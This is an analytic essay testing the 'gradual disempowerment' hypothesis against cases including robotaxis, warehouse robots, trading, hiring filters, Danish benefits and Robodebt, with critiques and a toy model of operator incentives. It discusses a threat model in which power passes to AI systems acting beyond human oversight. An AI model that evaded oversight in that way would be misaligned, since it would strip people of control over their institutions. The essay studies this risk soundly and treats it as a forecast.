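Many people would rather not deal with a human. Most of the job applicants in the Philippines who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. A chatbot answers at three in the morning, and a person with a stammer may find typing to it much easier than a phone call. Denmark's automatic pandemic payment was quick because officials didn't have to review each case. Some of these people would be worse off if the law made everyone see an official.

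The laws described here let people who want a human have one, and spread the cost over everyone else. In the airline example, the cost is 80 cents a message, which passengers would presumably pay through slightly higher fares. Passengers who were happy with the chatbot get nothing for that money, but without a human to contact, each person who gave up would lose €250. That looks like a good trade even if the real costs are several times higher.

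Institutions can also require something of people without banning their machines. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has done this for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

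Submissions roughly doubled despite the cap, from about 800 in previous editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026, though there might have been even more without the cap. The video rule seems more promising because it tests what the committee is worried about. An author could still read out a script written by an AI, but it would be embarrassing to do so under their own name and then fail to answer a simple question about the proof.

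Watching the videos would also take time, about 280 hours to see each ten-minute video once, but that is modest when divided among a large committee. Authors who write good papers with an AI's help but find it hard to speak English on camera have the most to lose. They could speak their own language, with subtitles, and still show whether they understand the work.

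## Whether the cases add up to a loss of human power

A right to speak to a person or to pay in cash protects people in one kind of dealing, while the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about all such dealings together. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What changed | Who decided | Measured effect on people | Human route | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 94 | One lane each way, planned for automated vehicles | State transport department and a private developer | None yet | The other lanes | Still only a pilot |
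| City streets | Very little, as robotaxis use them as they are | Robotaxi companies and state regulators | Fewer injury crashes | Walking, driving, ordinary taxis | Nothing to reverse, though California ordered Waymo off freeways |
| Amazon's warehouses | Whole floors, fenced and marked for robots | Amazon | Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones | Only in warehouses without robots | None |
| Stock exchanges | Quotes, order matching and trading rules | Exchanges and the SEC | Cheaper trades, less a small cost from speed races | No practical one | None, though regulators added pauses |
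| Websites | Extra formats and tools for AI agents | Site owners and browser makers | Unmeasured | The ordinary page | Easy so far |
| Amazon's shop | Barriers to outside agents | Amazon, then the courts | Unmeasured | The ordinary shop | Court overturned the injunction, but Amazon still blocks agents |
| Hiring | Filters, rankings and AI interviews | Employers and software suppliers | More job offers in one trial of AI interviews, harm from filters unknown | Often none at the first stage | Little sign of any |
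| Danish law | Criteria that software can check | Parliament | Fast automatic payments, mixed opinions on the rest | Exemptions, on request | None |
| Robodebt | Debts calculated from averaged income | Australian government | False debts on a huge scale | Only by disproving the debt | Yes, after years |

The effects on people are mixed, but the column on who decided is more consistent. Voters had some indirect say in Michigan, Denmark and Australia, while warehouse workers, job applicants and people who use screen readers had almost none before the changes were made. Robodebt is the only adaptation in the table that a government fully undid, and it was unlawful, which most adaptations aren't.

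These cases are well documented partly because something interesting happened or went wrong. They are therefore not a random sample, and counting them can't show how common any outcome is.

### When it pays an operator to adapt

A simple model helps to explain why some operators adapt early and others never do. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *m* be machines' share of use, *b* the operator's gain per machine user and *k* the cost of the change per user. Let *h* be the harm to each human user that the operator itself has to bear, for example because people sue or leave. The operator adapts when

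*mb* > *k* + (1 − *m*)*h*

which is the same as *m* > (*k* + *h*)/(*b* + *h*).

Suppose *b* is 2, *k* is 0.2 and *h* is 1. The operator then adapts once machines make up more than 1.2/3, or 40%, of use. If the harm falls entirely on other people, *h* is 0 for the operator, and it adapts once their share passes 0.2/2, or 10%.

Between 10% and 40%, an operator that doesn't bear the harm will make a change that does more harm than good. At 25%, for instance, the operator gains 0.5 per user and spends 0.2, but its human users lose 0.75 between them, for a net loss of 0.45.

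Adaptation then attracts more machines. Suppose their share of use rises from 15% before the change to 50% after it, because the service now suits them and some people have stopped using it or send an agent instead. If a new law then makes the operator bear all the harm, the operator will still keep the change, because it gains 1 per user and pays only 0.5 for the harm. It can't recover the 0.2 it spent on the change, and if undoing the change costs another 0.2, it will go back only if machines' share falls below about 27%. So a law that would have prevented the change at 15% won't lead the operator to undo it at 50%.

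Social scientists call it lock-in when a choice lasts because everyone has built around it, whether or not it was technically the best. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, which Britain settled by law in 1846 after a long commercial fight.

Stock exchanges fit the model well, because no exchange could now bring back the trading floor on its own. Websites fit too, because adding a text file takes little effort and site owners feel hardly any of the harm to people who can't use the ordinary page. For hiring filters, *h* is close to zero, because a recruiter loses nothing when the software rejects a good applicant. The Australian government treated *h* as zero under Robodebt until courts and an inquiry held it accountable.

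Other cases don't fit. Amazon's shop earns less from an outside agent that skips the adverts, so *b* may be negative, in which case no share of machines is large enough. Amazon built its own assistant into the same shop, so *b* depends on who owns the machine. On city streets, Waymo bore most of the cost of adapting, by building a car that could cope with the street. In warehouses and Danish ministries, the operator chooses *m* itself. Amazon bought the robots and laid out the floor for them as one decision, rather than in response to a growing number of robots it hadn't chosen.

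The model also leaves out competition, which can push an operator to adapt at a lower share because its rivals have adapted. It holds *h* constant, although a counter or a cash till costs more per person as fewer people use it.

Laws on warehouse quotas and human contact, and lawsuits like the one against Workday, are all attempts to raise *h*. If the model is right, they do the most good before an operator has rebuilt everything around machines.

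### The argument in six steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it.

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour, taxes and consent, and this need quietly does much of the work.
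3. As machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful things, machines will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence each other, so a loss in one spreads to the rest.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they have no way back.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Pay for labour has been around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so businesses need people as workers and customers. States have needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, think this need is a large part of why governments became more responsive and extended political rights.

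Their main evidence for what happens without that need is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, makes the same comparison but overstates it by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say. This fits the hypothesis better than poverty would, since the hypothesis is about influence rather than income. Norway is a harder case for the hypothesis because it had a solid democracy before it found oil and kept it afterward. So a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes may still answer to them if they secured their rights first.

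A government needs the work and taxes of people on benefits less than anyone's. Denmark paid them quickly while Australia hounded them, so need can't fully explain how governments treat people. But in both countries most adults still worked and paid tax, and they would expect decent treatment if they lost a job. No country has yet shown how a government treats people when it doesn't need most of them.

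On the third step, the cases show machines replacing people in particular jobs, such as the floor brokers and the clerks who typed quotes, but not a fall in overall demand for human labor. Good wages wouldn't rule out a later fall, though. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. That may well be right, but it means the hypothesis is hard to test early, when a test would be most useful.

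The most worrying part of the third step concerns police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that relied on machines instead would have much less to fear from its own people, though none of the cases provides evidence about this.

Hiring filters illustrate the fourth step on a small scale. Companies already rewarded recruiters for filling jobs quickly and cheaply, and software is faster and cheaper than people.

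The best example of the fifth step is from a century ago, when American car interests turned their economic power into legal and cultural power over the street, much as the paper describes tobacco companies doing. But links between systems can also help people. An Australian inquiry exposed Robodebt, and a California regulator pulled Waymo off the freeways within a week. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and claim only that such links have no built-in tendency to help people.

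They also warn that fixing one system can weaken another. If machines took most jobs and the state supported everyone, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a problem for the token tax, which *Position* recommends that governments adopt before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. A government that lived on the proceeds would get its income from AI companies, as an oil state gets its income from oil. The tax could still pay for useful things, but it wouldn't restore the dependence on citizens that, on this argument, protects them.

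The sixth step is the furthest from anything observed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even large-scale delegation of decisions isn't enough for permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Most cases in the table fall well short of permanent disempowerment by that standard. For example, Denmark's parliament could amend its laws next year.

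Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, thinks such options would decay. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions that bypass human judgement lose the expertise needed to restore it, and reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, since a trading floor would be hard to reopen without specialists. The time estimates deserve no weight, because they come from equations that assume the decay and not from any real institution.

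### Resistance and backlash

Jedlička objects that the story contains only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in it do little as they lose influence. Historically, people have fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

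People also respond to what they expect, as they do in a bank run. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the case where people react to the approach of powerful AI strongly enough to redirect its development before it arrives. On this view, if enough people believed a warning about gradual disempowerment, their reaction could keep it from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their paper answers part of it. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms against handing over too much, so it is a slight overstatement to say they consider no opposing forces. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each one gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more people will try to get around it. They also think a state equipped with AI could predict and suppress unrest.

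The machine-breakers are weaker evidence for Jedlička's argument than they might be, since he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. In the cases here, resistance worked when objectors had an institution with the power to stop something. California's motor vehicle department had that power over Waymo, but Washtenaw County didn't have it over Interstate 94. So the missing feedback is real, but it works through courts, regulators and unions, which are among the things that will weaken if the hypothesis is right.

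Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. Europe protects workers, China controls its companies tightly and the United States mostly leaves them alone, so a single "global and permanent" loss of influence seems unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that if countries that keep people involved grow more slowly, the most powerful economies could end up being the ones whose people have the least say. Much therefore depends on the size of that disadvantage, which is probably small for a rule about chatbots and refunds but could be very large for an army.

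Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. This leaves much less to disagree about, because a revolt after 30 years of declining human influence would hardly refute the gradual account.

### AI as the latest bureaucracy

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and a co-author instead treat AI as a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each reduces a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. These summaries leave information out, and different summaries favour different groups. The essay mainly addresses predictions about superhuman AI and doesn't discuss gradual disempowerment by name, but it challenges that hypothesis in two places.

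One objection is that human influence was never as secure as the first step of the argument implies. Markets and bureaucracies have been displacing older, more personal arrangements for two centuries, often with little regard for the people affected. On this view, AI continues an old struggle instead of starting a new one. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those markets and bureaucracies still depended on people. A clerk could bend a rule, and a state that starved its workforce would eventually fail.

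The other question is whether a government could do without its officials. Officials spend much of their time weighing goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed now against reviving the economy later, and no amount of computing can determine how much of one to give up for the other. Even if thousands of perfect AI agents carried out a leader's order exactly, as enthusiasts imagine, someone would still have to tell them what to prefer. The essay also questions whether AI handles unusual cases as well as a person who can rethink the rule. Unlike the first doubt, this one depends on how good the models are and could soon be out of date.

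Dictators may also be disappointed by predictive software. Punishing dissent teaches people to hide it, which deprives the software of the data it needs to predict the next protest. The essay cites Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, so the central authorities took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. A language model fed on flattering reports could make the same kind of mistake.

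The paper's "hesitant bet" is that AI-assisted bureaucracy will be harder to control than its critics fear or its supporters hope. This is only partly good news for ordinary people, because a system that nobody fully controls may frustrate a tyrant but will be just as hard for a citizen with a complaint to influence.

### Institutions that decay from within

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) reach a bleaker conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues, using a different argument. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as the rule of law, universities and the press. By an institution they mean the shared norms that make a hospital or a court more than a building with staff. They argue that AI erodes expertise because people stop practising it, cuts out the arguments and second thoughts through which institutions correct themselves,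 and isolates people who used to work things out together.

People could lose power while institutions still needed them and they were still formally in charge, so evidence about jobs or tax revenue wouldn't count against this. Robodebt closely fits the second charge because it removed the caseworker's check.

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract of a response by Andrew Perlman, who argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when the fair comparison is with institutions as they are. The Dutch officials who cut a student's grant because she could sew are a good reason to take this seriously. Another is the AI interviewer in the Philippines, which led to more job offers than human interviewers did. If AI harmed institutions "at every turn," the harm should have appeared in that case too.

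In an April 2026 review of the exchange for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz suggests that the two sides disagree partly about how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh harms and benefits one use at a time. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution, because a society may not be able to rebuild an institution it has lost. Horwitz also thinks that the decay began well before AI and that AI is speeding it up.

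Hartzog and Silbey discussed some of these questions on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* in March 2026 (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). The conversation covered the tension between their sweeping diagnosis and their more modest remedies, and the case for AI tools designed for a single institution. If a court could safely use a tool built for courts, much of the danger would come from what institutions buy and how they use it, both of which they could still change.

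### People who exploit predictable machines

A machine that follows a rule gives an advantage to anyone who learns the rule. Pedestrians can gain this advantage over robotaxis, and job applicants over the software that screens them. Chinese officials whose promotion depended on GDP learned to inflate the figures, and the Knight essay predicts that they will try to manipulate any model that assesses them, perhaps by having their staff write documents for it to read.

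People can exploit the predictability of machines, which complicates the idea that they simply lose power as machines spread. But this advantage is unevenly shared. Anyone can make a self-driving car stop by stepping off a kerb, while only a few firms can afford to race for outdated quotes on the London Stock Exchange. Chicago's grain grades rewarded the elevator owners, not the farmers.

The gain from exploiting machines also tends not to last. Once every applicant has a polished summary, nobody gains from one. Operators respond with fences, harder puzzles and more assertive cars, which affect people who never exploited anything. In the model, exploitation lowers *b*. If *b* falls from 2 to 1.5, an operator that bears the harm waits until machines reach 48% of use instead of 40%, while one that doesn't bear it may prefer to put up the fence.

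People can also outwit a machine without having a say in its design. A pedestrian who makes a robotaxi wait saves a few seconds, but the company still decides how the car will behave in the future.

### Power for machines or for their owners

In every row of the table, the power that people lost went to other people. Amazon sets the pace in its warehouses. Exchanges sell speed, and a few trading firms buy it. Employers and their suppliers choose the filters, and ministers chose Robodebt. In each case, the machine's owner could take back any power it has by changing the software or switching it off.

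Most of the debate is about a small group of people gaining power through AI. Kulveit and colleagues raise a further possibility, that a great deal of power passes to the AI systems themselves because they act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee. Present evidence shows that the first danger is real, but a shift of power to AI systems is still a forecast.

Familiar remedies such as competition law, liability, unions and taxes apply if owners are gaining power, but they won't help much if the owners aren't in control either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. During that intermediate stage, anyone without a good AI system would be at a disadvantage.

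In trading, owners can be in charge and still have little choice. No machine forces trading firms to race for speed, but no firm can safely stop on its own. The SEC could change the rules for all of them at once. If no regulator had that power, the owners would be running a system that none of them could alter.

Owning the machines may not protect people forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who hope to live on shares in AI companies could lose power in the same way, though the aristocrats' decline was slow and fairly comfortable.

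*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, expresses less concern about politics, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true of their legal powers, and voting has already led to the warehouse quota laws. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would matter as much under a government that no longer needed voters for anything else. Norway's experience suggests that elections can still matter as much, at least for a few decades and in a country that still needs its people to work.

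### How to tell lost influence from worse service

A service can improve while the people who use it lose influence over its rules. Suppose a benefits office automates its decisions and cuts the average wait from 30 days to five. Before the change, 50 people a year showed that a rule was unfair, and the office amended the rule in ten of those cases. Afterwards, 50 people a year bring equally good evidence, but the office amends the rule only once. Claimants get a much better service but have a tenth of the influence, and a satisfaction survey would record the change as a success.

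Kulveit and colleagues call the large-scale version relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. To detect it, they propose that economists track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

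Several of these would measure automation rather than influence. An AI system might make 90% of a company's purchases while a manager could still overrule any of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. *Who's in Charge?* argues similarly that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily harmful to an individual, since the effect depends on whether it distorts their beliefs, values or actions. How often people take a machine's advice is therefore weak evidence by itself that they have lost power.

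It would be more useful to record what happens when people try to change something. The table gives examples.

| Setting | Sign of worse service | Sign of lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved lane | Longer journeys for human drivers | Traffic falls below the state's own threshold, drivers object, and the lane stays closed to them |
| Warehouse | More strains | Workers' requests for a slower pace succeed less often than at similar sites without robots |
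| Stock exchange | Wider spreads | Regulators drop a rule they still favour because trading can't continue without the firms that oppose it |
| Website | Features missing from the ordinary page | Disabled users' objections change web standards less often than before |
| Benefits office | Longer waits or more errors | A court finds a rule unlawful and the ministry can't or won't change the software |

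Researchers would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and record how long each took and what it cost. They would also have to survey people who never complained, because a fall in objections could mean either that people are content or that they have given up.

Researchers could test the wider hypothesis by comparing countries or regions as AI's share of their tax revenue grows. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that come to rely less on taxing wages should become less likely to do what most voters want, even where incomes are rising, and slower to correct mistakes that voters have noticed. The comparison would have to allow for how strong each country's democracy was beforehand, as the case of Norway shows. If governments kept responding to voters as before while the share of revenue from wages fell by half, that would be good evidence against the second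 step of the argument.
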